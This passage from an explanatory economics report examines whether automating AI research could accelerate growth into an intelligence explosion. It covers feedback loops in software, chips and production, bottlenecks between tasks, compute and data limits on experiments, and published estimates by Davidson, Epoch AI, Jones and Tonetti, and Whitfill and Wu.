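The last column gives the factor by which each loop could multiply effective computing power. The figure for chip production is based on energy captured on Earth, and using all of the sun's output would multiply it by another 10^9. The probabilities assume that AI already does all the work in the loop, and they leave aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

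Davidson and colleagues start with a return of 5 for chip technology and lower it to 3 to account for the share of human thinking. They then double it to 6, because better chips allow developers to train more capable models as well as run more copies. They reduce it to about 4 to account for the loss of easy ideas, and somewhat further because some experts expect the present approach to chipmaking to reach fundamental limits. They still consider the return comfortably above 1, but assign only a 65% chance of acceleration, which suggests that they put limited trust in the estimate.

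Growth in chip production would accelerate under almost any assumption about how hard research is. Robots that can build more robots give exponential growth, as in the earlier case of machines that build machines. Any improvement in the robots then raises the growth rate, unless the difficulty of extracting raw materials rises faster than the robots improve. Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has more than made up for scarce materials in the past.

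The returns of the loops add up, as in the network model, so the combined loop should be more likely to accelerate than any single one. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one loop accelerating would be 83% for software and chip technology and 97% for all three. The stated figures of 75% and 90% are lower because the loops could fail for the same reasons. For example, all three would be weak if more intelligence hardly helped research. Davidson and colleagues conclude that both very fast acceleration and no acceleration are more plausible than separate estimates would suggest.

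These probabilities are rough judgements. They don't independently support the network model, because Tom Davidson is an author of both and both start from similar estimates for chips and software.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI laboratories can record their own work as training data. Much of the knowledge in chip companies is in the heads of specialists, who teach it to apprentices, and the companies' experiments are physical. The sector with the largest weight in the network model may therefore be harder to automate than software research. Factory work would probably come last because it needs advanced robots.

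Because these delays differ so much in length, progress could be uneven. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and chips and factories later produce a slower acceleration. In another, neither software nor chip technology is enough to make progress accelerate, but a loop that includes factories is. Progress in that loop begins at roughly the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and accelerates until effective computing power doubles every few months or faster. In that case, an early slowdown in software would not rule out a later explosion.

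### Increasing returns from training once

The network model leaves out training, which is a separate source of increasing returns because a developer can train a model once and run it many times. Epoch AI notes that companies commonly use tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

Let T be the computing power spent on training a model and I the computing power spent on running it. The argument needs two assumptions:

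- With the same model, twice as many copies produce twice as much output.
- If a developer multiplies T by some factor x, the same output needs x^c times less I.

Together, they imply that

output = constant × I × T^c

Developers can make the trade in the second assumption with several techniques. They can train a small model for longer than usual, which takes more compute in training but less to run the model. They can also use less compute in training and have the model generate many answers and keep the best. Epoch AI's earlier work on such techniques suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

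Suppose a company uses 10^26 calculations for training and another 10^26 for running the model. If c is 1, doubling either one doubles output. Doubling both quadruples output, because the company has twice as many copies and each is twice as productive for the computing power it uses. Computing power therefore has increasing returns even if nobody invents a better algorithm or chip.

Epoch AI applies this to an imaginary economy in which AI makes chips and chips are the only kind of capital. With K as the number of chips, half of them for training and half for running AI, and c equal to 1, the equations are

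dK/dt = K × T / 2

dT/dt = K / 2

T is now the total computing power spent on training so far. Starting from K = 1 and T = 1, the number of chips first doubles after 1.05 units of time. The second doubling takes 0.65 units and the third 0.43, and the solution becomes infinite 3.14 units after the start. The length of a unit is arbitrary, so these figures illustrate accelerating growth and are not a forecast.

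In the network model, a c of 1 would double the strength of every loop that adds computing power. The weights would become 10 for chip research, 1.07 for general research and 2 for production, while software would stay at 1. Growth would then accelerate once AI did about 7% of the tasks in every sector, rather than 13%. The same effect doubles the estimate for chip technology from 3 to 6, so adding it to that estimate again would count it twice.

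Developers can usually trade computing power for training against computing power for running only within a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that returns still increase under this limit as long as T and I grow together and their ratio stays within this range. But every good needs some minimum amount of computing power. A model needs at least about one calculation to produce a word of text, and at some point more training stops improving its performance on any given task. Computing power would then have increasing returns only for a certain number of doublings, which may differ between goods.

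The assumption about copies is also generous, as Epoch AI acknowledges for the economy as a whole. Doubling the supply of one service would lower its price, so the value of output would less than double. In research, a λ below 1 makes increasing returns from training smaller but does not rule them out.

### Growth when people choose how much to invest

The network model takes investment rates as given, whereas *GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, calculates how much investment is worthwhile. Its first part turns spending on chips, factories and research into effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as additional computation. The second uses that computing power to determine which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available for them. The third calculates output, part of which is reinvested in AI. A simulated planner chooses the investment that gives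 people the most valuable stream of consumption over time, given that expanding too quickly is expensive.

The simulation also has bottlenecks between tasks. Its default value of σ is about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do hold output back much more than in the network model. Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output may grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. For growth to pass 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, AI must be able to do roughly 50–70% of tasks.

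They then add three obstacles at once: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. With all three, the economy still grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies grew in the 20th century. Growth becomes explosive only around when AI can do every task.

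GATE omits technical progress outside AI, which would raise growth. On the other hand, it does not separately model robotics or the slow spread of new technology through companies. It also lacks the software explosion that some AI researchers expect. In GATE, software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000%.

With its default settings, GATE puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, far above actual investment. That is about 24% of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data-centre project. The reasoning is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so even an enormous investment would pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by a few years. The figure barely changes when Potlogea and Ho assume that companies capture only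 part of the benefit. Adding investor uncertainty lowers it to about 15% of world output.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap, including fear of regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of robots and a tendency to assume that the future will resemble the past. They treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may see something that isn't in the model. Either way, the gap weakens the growth forecasts, because the simulated growth depends on the investment. The world did not invest $25 trillion in 2025, so it has already diverged from the simulation. By default, GATE predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

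The finding about bottlenecks is more robust, since growth still accelerated when they made the bottlenecks much tighter. They conclude that it is hard to justify being nearly certain either that AI will cause explosive growth this century or that it will not.

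## When the remaining human tasks hold back the rest

The thresholds so far mostly assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, so more of one task can make up for any shortage of another. Many tasks are harder to replace than that, so σ is below 1. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs surgeons, and houses still need builders even if architectural drawings are free.

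### A ceiling on output

For any σ other than 1, the task equation becomes

Y = (a₁ × X₁^p + a₂ × X₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ

The Xs are again the quantities of the tasks, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1. With σ at 0.5, p is −1 and the equation simplifies to

1/Y = a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂ + …

Suppose that every task starts at a quantity of 1. Output is then also 1, and each task's weight equals its share of total spending. Now machines make some tasks unlimited while the others stay as they were. The terms for the unlimited tasks fall to zero. If those tasks had a share s of spending, 1/Y falls from 1 to 1 − s, so output rises by a factor of

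1/(1 − s)

If half of the tasks become unlimited, output at most doubles. It rises at most tenfold if 90% do, and at most a hundredfold if 99% do. When σ is 1 there is no ceiling, because an unlimited quantity of any one task makes output unlimited.

For other values of σ below 1, the factor is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)):

| Share of spending on tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
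|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | no ceiling |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | no ceiling |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | no ceiling |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 | no ceiling |

The first two rows use examples from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the most detailed attempt to measure these bottlenecks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so if σ is 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by at most 2%. They estimate that all the work a person could do remotely with a computer makes up roughly a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, an unlimited supply of that work would raise output by less than a fifth.

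The table is too pessimistic because it leaves everyone else's work unchanged, when displaced office workers could take other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain in the 33% row would rise from 19% to about 48% at a σ of 0.3. Growth could also be fast on the way to the ceiling. With σ at 0.5, the 50% gain in the same row would add about four percentage points a year to growth if it arrived within a decade.

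Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. They cite a survey with a mean estimate of 0.3 and two newer studies with ranges of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These figures should be upper bounds on σ, because they also reflect firms' ability to move a task from people to machines.

Spending on computers also suggests that σ is below 1. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were 1, the share would have stayed the same for a fixed set of tasks and risen as computers took over new ones. Both kinds of evidence come from the economy as a whole, though, and σ could be quite different for research tasks.

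### Cost disease

Spending shifts towards whatever stays scarce. The economist William Baumol described this in the 1960s for activities such as live music. A string quartet still needs four players, but their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising, so concerts become relatively expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and Aghion, Jones and Jones applied it to automation.

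In an example economy, σ is 0.5, half of spending goes to tasks that improve by 10% a year, and the other half goes to tasks that improve by 1% a year.

| Year | Share of spending on fast-improving tasks | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 25 | 11% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Output growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending shares. As the fast-improving tasks become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further improvements in those tasks add less to growth. Output growth therefore approaches 1%, the rate of the slow tasks. If σ were 1, the shares would stay at one half and growth would stay at 5.5%.

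New automation works against this by moving tasks from the slow group to the fast one. It also explains why the capital share stayed stable through a century of automation, which Zeira's model could not explain. Each newly automated task raises the capital share, while cheaper machines lower it. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones and X. Liu showed in 2024 that the two effects can offset each other and keep growth steady long before automation is complete.

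### Automation in the American record

Jones and Tonetti use a task model of this kind to ask how much past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm moves a task from people to machines when the machine becomes the cheaper option. At that moment the costs are equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to growth. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have. Their equation for the growth of technology is

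growth of A = baseline + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline consists of people's improvement at individual tasks and any gains unrelated to automation. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, A grew by 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline contributed −0.1 points at most, which means that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. In all six of the sectors they study, the gap is above 3 points. They consider slow human improvement plausible, since a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950. (The official statistics already count longer schooling separately.)

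They then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved at their historical pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Cost disease would have reduced the capital share almost to zero, compared with an actual 42%, and at least 87% of the growth in technology would have disappeared. Past growth therefore required both better machines and a steady transfer of tasks to them.

The weakest part of the estimate is the number of automated tasks. No official series exists, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines took them over. For private business, it estimated the automated share at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the estimated gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and nearly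 all the growth would be attributed to the baseline. The result is therefore interesting as a first measurement, but it is not a settled fact about American growth.

### A slow explosion

The second half of the paper projects this history forward. In its model, people and machines do both production and research, new ideas make machines better, and better machines take over more tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, AI continues the broad pattern since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. The second assumes that the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, with machines taking over 4.2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Income then becomes infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion slow, but growth in that simulation must pass 30% a year before 2060.

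The January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper explains the slow start in more detail. It sets σ at 0.5 and takes its research difficulty from Bloom and colleagues, with λ at 1, β at 3 and r at one-third. In this version, ideas have a large effect on machines, and higher output also funds more machines and research. With the capital share at its long-run value, the combined strength of the feedback is 1.40, well above the threshold of 1. But growth starts at only 1.4% a year, so the formula for T gives 1/(0.40 × 0.014), or about 178 years until output becomes infinite.

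By 2040, output per person is 4% above the path it would have followed at constant growth, and by 2060 it is 19% above. These figures hardly depend on what eventually happens to the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate three endings:

- Machines take over every task at some date, and growth explodes.
- People keep a small, permanent set of tasks. Growth rises for decades and then falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.
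- The human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth still explodes, because machines take over the remaining tasks at an ever faster rate.

The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so data from those years might not show whether an economy is heading for infinity or near-stagnation.

The projections depend much more on how productive research is. If AI gives research productivity a one-time 25% boost, beyond the gains already in the model, output after 20 years is 22% above the constant-growth path instead of 4%. Jones and Tonetti are also still revising the paper. Between January and March, they lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3, and their estimate of the gap between machines and people fell from 6.2 to 3.6 points.

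The paper's January projections are a good illustration of the divide between economists and AI optimists, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). He attributes the divide largely to economists' belief in weak links, their term for essential tasks that limit everything else. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post about related work by Charles Jones, describes rapid progress in AI as quite compatible with a modest effect on growth.

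A reply on another blog, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of the framework but disputes the dates. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because of earlier automation. Historical data cannot settle this disagreement, because Jones and Tonetti's results range from 2.5% growth to infinite income, depending on whether the whole economy or only the computer industry is the better guide.

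### Research as a chain of tasks

Bottlenecks in research matter more than those in any single industry because research drives all the feedback loops. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. But in the published version of the essay, he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

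He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the dangers, because an attacker needs to damage only one link to do great harm. AI that was superhuman at software engineering could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had automated enough tasks to raise incomes much.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three quantities that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The σ = 0.5 equation shows how they interact. The table gives the factor by which research effort rises if people's tasks stay the same.

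| Share of research tasks done by AI | AI 10 times as productive as people | AI 100 times as productive | AI unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

When AI does 60% of the tasks, making it ten times better at them raises research effort by only 13%. Extending the AI to 90% of the tasks without that improvement more than doubles research effort. In this example, greater intelligence therefore adds little unless it also lets AI do new kinds of work.

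The tasks that are hard to automate differ by field. In the presentation *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Georgia Tech economist Oettl (2026) contrasts software with drug discovery and chip design. A new drug or chip needs physical tests, whereas AI can repeat nearly the whole cycle of writing and testing software thousands of times on a computer. Bottlenecks should therefore be weakest in software, although large experiments may need more computing power than researchers have.

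### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Each ceiling in the first table applies only while the set of human tasks stays fixed. If AI does half of all tasks this year, 90% a few years later and 99% soon after that, the ceiling rises from 2 to 10 to 100 and may never limit growth much. This possibility is the main reply to the bottleneck argument, and Davidson and colleagues rely on it when they consider values of σ below 1.

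We can work out how fast AI would have to take over tasks in the simplest case, the software loop on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose AI is so abundant that the remaining human tasks limit research. If AI takes over 1% of those tasks, the same researchers can concentrate on the other 99%, and research effort rises by 1/(1 − σ) percent, or 2% if σ is 0.5. The increase is larger than in the earlier examples, where people did not move between tasks.

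Let x be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that AI takes over whenever the AI workforce grows by 1%. Each 1% of growth in the AI workforce then raises research effort by x/(1 − σ) percent, and in the long run it improves software by r times that amount. The loop accelerates if

r × x / (1 − σ) > 1

If σ is close to 1, a small x is enough. Rapid automation cannot make a loop with r below 1 explosive, because research effort cannot keep growing faster than the AI workforce. If x were above 1 − σ, the AI's tasks would eventually become the scarce ones.

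The table translates the condition into the share of remaining human tasks that AI must take over each time the AI workforce doubles.

| σ between research tasks | Required if r = 1.2 | Required if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 7% |

With σ at 0.5 and r at 1.2, the threshold is met only if people are left with about 6% of their original research tasks after ten doublings of the AI workforce. The threshold depends on the share of tasks people lose per doubling, not per year, so they must lose tasks faster as the doublings speed up.

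Past automation was far slower than the example requires. Between 1975 and 2023, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 25 times, while the human share of tasks in private business fell from 45% to 19%, by Jones and Tonetti's figures. The share therefore fell by about 3% per doubling, compared with the 25% required in the example. If AI follows the pattern of earlier computers, automation will be far too slow to stop bottlenecks from holding back growth.

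The comparison probably understates what AI can do. Transistors are a poor measure of an AI workforce, because earlier computers could do only what they were programmed to do, whereas one AI system can learn many kinds of work. The requirement also applies to research on software, where the tasks are digital, while the historical figure includes shops and building sites. Oettl cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the task capability of AI in software doubles about every four months. However, doing longer tasks of a familiar kind is not the same as doing new kinds of tasks, and nobody has measured x for research directly.

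The last few tasks may also take the longest to automate. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably do for several decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. None of these is a step in AI research, so they could limit the wider economy without stopping a software loop. In research, the last task left to people may be choosing which problem to work on. Suppose people did all research tasks at the start, then permanently kept 5% of them and could all move to those. At a σ of 0.5, research effort would still rise up to 400-fold. This would be a one-time gain, and the loop would not accelerate for ever.

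### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues examine an AI system whose training depends on two algorithms, both of them necessary. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency is

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

This has the same form as the task equation with σ = 0.5. Suppose AI can improve only A₂, and the two algorithms initially account for equal shares of the cost.

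| Doublings of A₂ | Overall efficiency | Second algorithm's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.1% |

The first doubling improves overall efficiency by 33%, but the third doubling adds only 11%. The feedback weakens at the same pace, because a small gain in overall efficiency hardly improves the AI that does the research. A loop that starts above the threshold therefore stalls unless AI learns to improve the first algorithm too.

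A low natural limit on improvement also holds back progress. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already use 50% of its capacity, they can improve by at most a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues consider growth spurts likely, since AI will probably help more with some parts of model training than with others. They expect the largest gains where results are cheap to check, as in making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model architecture costs much more. A few months of very fast progress would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting explosion. To judge whether the progress would last, we would need to know which algorithms had improved and how much of the computing cost they still accounted for.

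### Acceleration in narrow skills

AI research may also accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI algorithms from the broad skills that raise economic output, and only the narrow skills are part of the software loop. AI could get steadily better at optimising algorithms while its ability to manage a building project or treat patients improves slowly.

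Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next one arrive 15% faster but reduces the effect of further efficiency gains on broad skills by 20%. After each doubling, broad skills then improve at 1.15 × 0.8, or 0.92 times their earlier rate. AI research accelerates, but its contribution to the economy grows more slowly. Broad skills would accelerate only if faster research more than offset the weaker effect of each efficiency gain.

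This outcome is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while other work may lack the data needed to train AI. The boundary between these two kinds of work would not be sharp. Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration might include much of coding and mathematics, where results are easy to check, and that the gains could eventually spread to harder tasks. The economic effects would be noticeable but very uneven.

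The network model captures this only partly, because it represents AI software as a single number, S, and a rise in S improves every sector. If better algorithms mostly improve narrow skills, software research benefits the other loops less than it does in the model.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Both sides can accept the same equations and still disagree about σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and about how quickly AI takes over the last of those tasks.

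Research spending would give some indication of σ. As AI becomes cheaper at a fixed set of research tasks, its share of spending should fall if σ is below 1 and stay constant if σ is 1. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish these shares. Currently there are no public figures even for how much of a laboratory's research budget goes to running AI researchers. The shares alone would not be enough to estimate σ, because AI's share also rises when it takes over new tasks. Someone would also have to keep a list of research tasks and record whether AI or a person does each one.

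The same list would show how fast tasks are being automated. Benjamin Jones proposes linking AI benchmarks to the tasks in particular fields, which would help identify the tasks that matter most. Studies of coding output can offer an early test in software by comparing how much faster people write code with how much sooner they finish a product.

Both sides expect the human share of tasks to fall, so a fall alone would not settle the dispute. They disagree about how fast it will fall relative to the growth of AI. If each doubling of the AI workforce removed a quarter of the remaining human tasks, bottlenecks would not stop a software loop with an r of 1.2 and a σ of 0.5. If successive doublings removed 25%, then 10%, then 3%, the same loop would hit its ceiling, even though AI might by then do almost all of the work.

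## Experiments, computing power and the limits of parallel research

AI research would still need experiments if AI took over everything human researchers do. Testing a new training method requires training models with and without it and comparing the results, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

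Full automation would greatly increase the number of researchers relative to the experiments they could run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers on its present chips, if AI researchers needed about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. In a software-only loop the number of chips stays fixed, so if the number of researchers rises a thousandfold, each has at most a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and data in five.

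### Can more thinking replace experiments?

How much the shortage of chips matters depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between researchers' work and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what a software loop needs in order to accelerate on fixed chips:

| σ between research labour and computing power | Condition for acceleration |
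|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's weight in research effort > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so research must get easier as software improves |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could already cause an explosion. The middle condition is also hard to meet. If labour and computing power had equal weight, r would have to exceed 2, but Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

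Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the way companies responded to changing prices. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more computing power per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on σ:

log(computing power per researcher) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of computing power)

If the relative price of computing power halves and σ is 1, companies use twice as much of it per researcher, so its share of spending stays the same. If σ is 2.58, they use six times as much.

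The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. There are fewer than 30 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu fit two versions of the model, which differ in what they count as the input that researchers work with.

| Input besides researchers | Estimated σ | Standard error |
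|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Number of experiments as large as the latest training run | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The raw version therefore allows for a software explosion, while the version with large experiments almost rules one out.

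The two versions give opposite results because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so many that wages became a smaller part of research costs. In the raw version, this means that companies replaced expensive labour with cheaper computing power. But the largest training runs have grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the price of computing power halves every 2.5 years, the largest run each year costs at least three times as much as the largest run the year before. In the version based on large experiments, companies therefore spent a growing share of their budgets on an input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if researchers could not do without it.

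### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they used for research in each year. Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always one-third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies a ratio of nine to one, although the two sources may define research differently. Both results would be biased if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it was constant and merely different from one-third.

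The assumption is especially awkward for the version with large experiments, because it holds the number of such experiments each company could run constant for a whole decade. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Once the regression controls for training compute, only the number of employees can respond to prices, and the employee counts include operations and product staff. This version's close fit (R² = 0.98) is therefore less impressive than it looks.

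Wages are uncertain too. Reliable accounts exist only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, so Whitfill and Wu fill the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. In robustness checks using only DeepMind's data, σ is 2.30 in the raw version and about zero in the other. Calculating the price of computing power differently lowers the raw estimate to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but any value below 1 would put a ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve.

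The raw version uses better data. If it were correct, though, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but the control moved it from 2.58 to about zero. The study covers few companies and uses rough inputs, so it is better evidence that the estimate depends on the size of useful experiments than it is for any particular value of σ.

### Smaller and better experiments

Defenders of the software loop reply that researchers can learn from much smaller experiments. If an experiment one-thousandth the size of the latest training run gives the same information as a full-size one, a company can run 1,000 times as many with the same computing power. Developers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform. With more researchers, a company could also design each experiment more carefully, or think longer about which ones to run.

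However, a fixed thousandfold saving is a one-time gain, and in Whitfill and Wu's model it changes neither σ nor the condition for acceleration. To keep the loop going, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at learning from small experiments. For example, if every doubling of software quality also halved the size of the experiments they needed, the number of useful experiments would grow along with the number of researchers, and the bottleneck would disappear. More efficient training algorithms don't have this effect by themselves, because they improve the experiments and the large training runs in the same proportion.

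Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but further research could improve methods for extrapolating from them.

### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

The history of language models gives one reason to doubt small experiments. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where this gain came from.

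Researchers trained small models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements changed the requirement by less than a factor of two. The largest gain came from moving from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a small modern transformer. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better datasets, they found a total gain of less than 100-fold at this scale.

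The transformer's advantage grew when they trained larger models to a higher accuracy. At a stricter target, the factor was 29 instead of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to the computing power of notable models in 2023, which gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
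| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |

Only the gains in the last row are about the same at every scale.

A fixed transformer design appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because developers train it with more computing power each year. When the same design is compared with a slightly simpler transformer, its advantage stays constant, so the measured rate of progress is zero. Part of the improvement that researchers usually credit to better algorithms may therefore come from using more chips. Estimates of r that rely on such figures would then be too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

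If training compute stopped growing, the algorithms developers already use would stop gaining from scale. A new algorithm could still get much better results from existing chips, but it might be harder to find. A method that works best in very large models may look unremarkable in a small test, so developers would have to use a lot of computing power to recognise its value.

The result extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and it is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have performed at sizes nobody has tried. Gundlach and colleagues report that two changes, the transformer and the better balance of model size and data, still account for most of the explained gain if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25%. Their study also ends in 2023, before much of the recent progress from reinforcement learning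 and from models that reason at length before answering. Those methods may depend on scale more or less than earlier ones did.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, but in an appendix they offer another explanation for it. They start with an extreme version of the problem. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the computing power used for training. The usual assumption is

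capability = A × T

so better algorithms help no matter how much computing power there is. If algorithms work only at sufficient scale, the equation might instead be

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Further increases in A add nothing until T grows, so even perfect AI researchers could not keep the loop going with a fixed stock of chips.

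But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train such models. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a small training run, and they could not have tested methods meant for computers far bigger than their own. If chips became the lasting constraint, researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of limited computing power, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Rapid improvement could then still be possible with a fixed supply of chips.

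We cannot easily tell from past data which explanation is right, because computing power grew throughout the period. The appendix shows that the historical pattern need not always hold. To show that the alternative would work, someone would have to keep finding large gains while holding training compute fixed.

### Training data as a further limit

Models also need training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Examples written by people become less useful once a model is better than the people who write them. *GATE* leaves out limits on data and acknowledges that this could make its predicted dates for automation too early.

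Researchers disagree about how much data matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most of what we call algorithmic progress is progress in data. If so, even researchers with excellent ideas about algorithms might run short of suitable data. Other researchers find that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of text matters less over time.

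Some training data come from a model's own work rather than from the internet. A model can attempt a mathematical problem or write a program, have the result checked automatically and learn from its successes. AI systems could also help to design new exercises like these. Cunningham and colleagues think companies may be able to expand this supply of data, whereas filtering poor material out of existing text probably gives only a one-time boost.

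Data is a weaker limit on a software loop than on the wider economy, because the research produces its own feedback. An AI researcher can change a training program, run it and see whether it became faster. In biology, feedback may require a laboratory test that takes weeks and produces noisy results. A shortage of data could therefore slow the spread of AI to other work without stopping AI research from accelerating.

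### A ceiling on useful research effort

If chips and data were plentiful, growth models would allow technology to improve at any speed, given enough researchers. At a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 41%, whether the increase is from 100 to 200 or from 100 billion to 200 billion.

Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a summary of a longer paper. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the production line, would let more engineers work at once.

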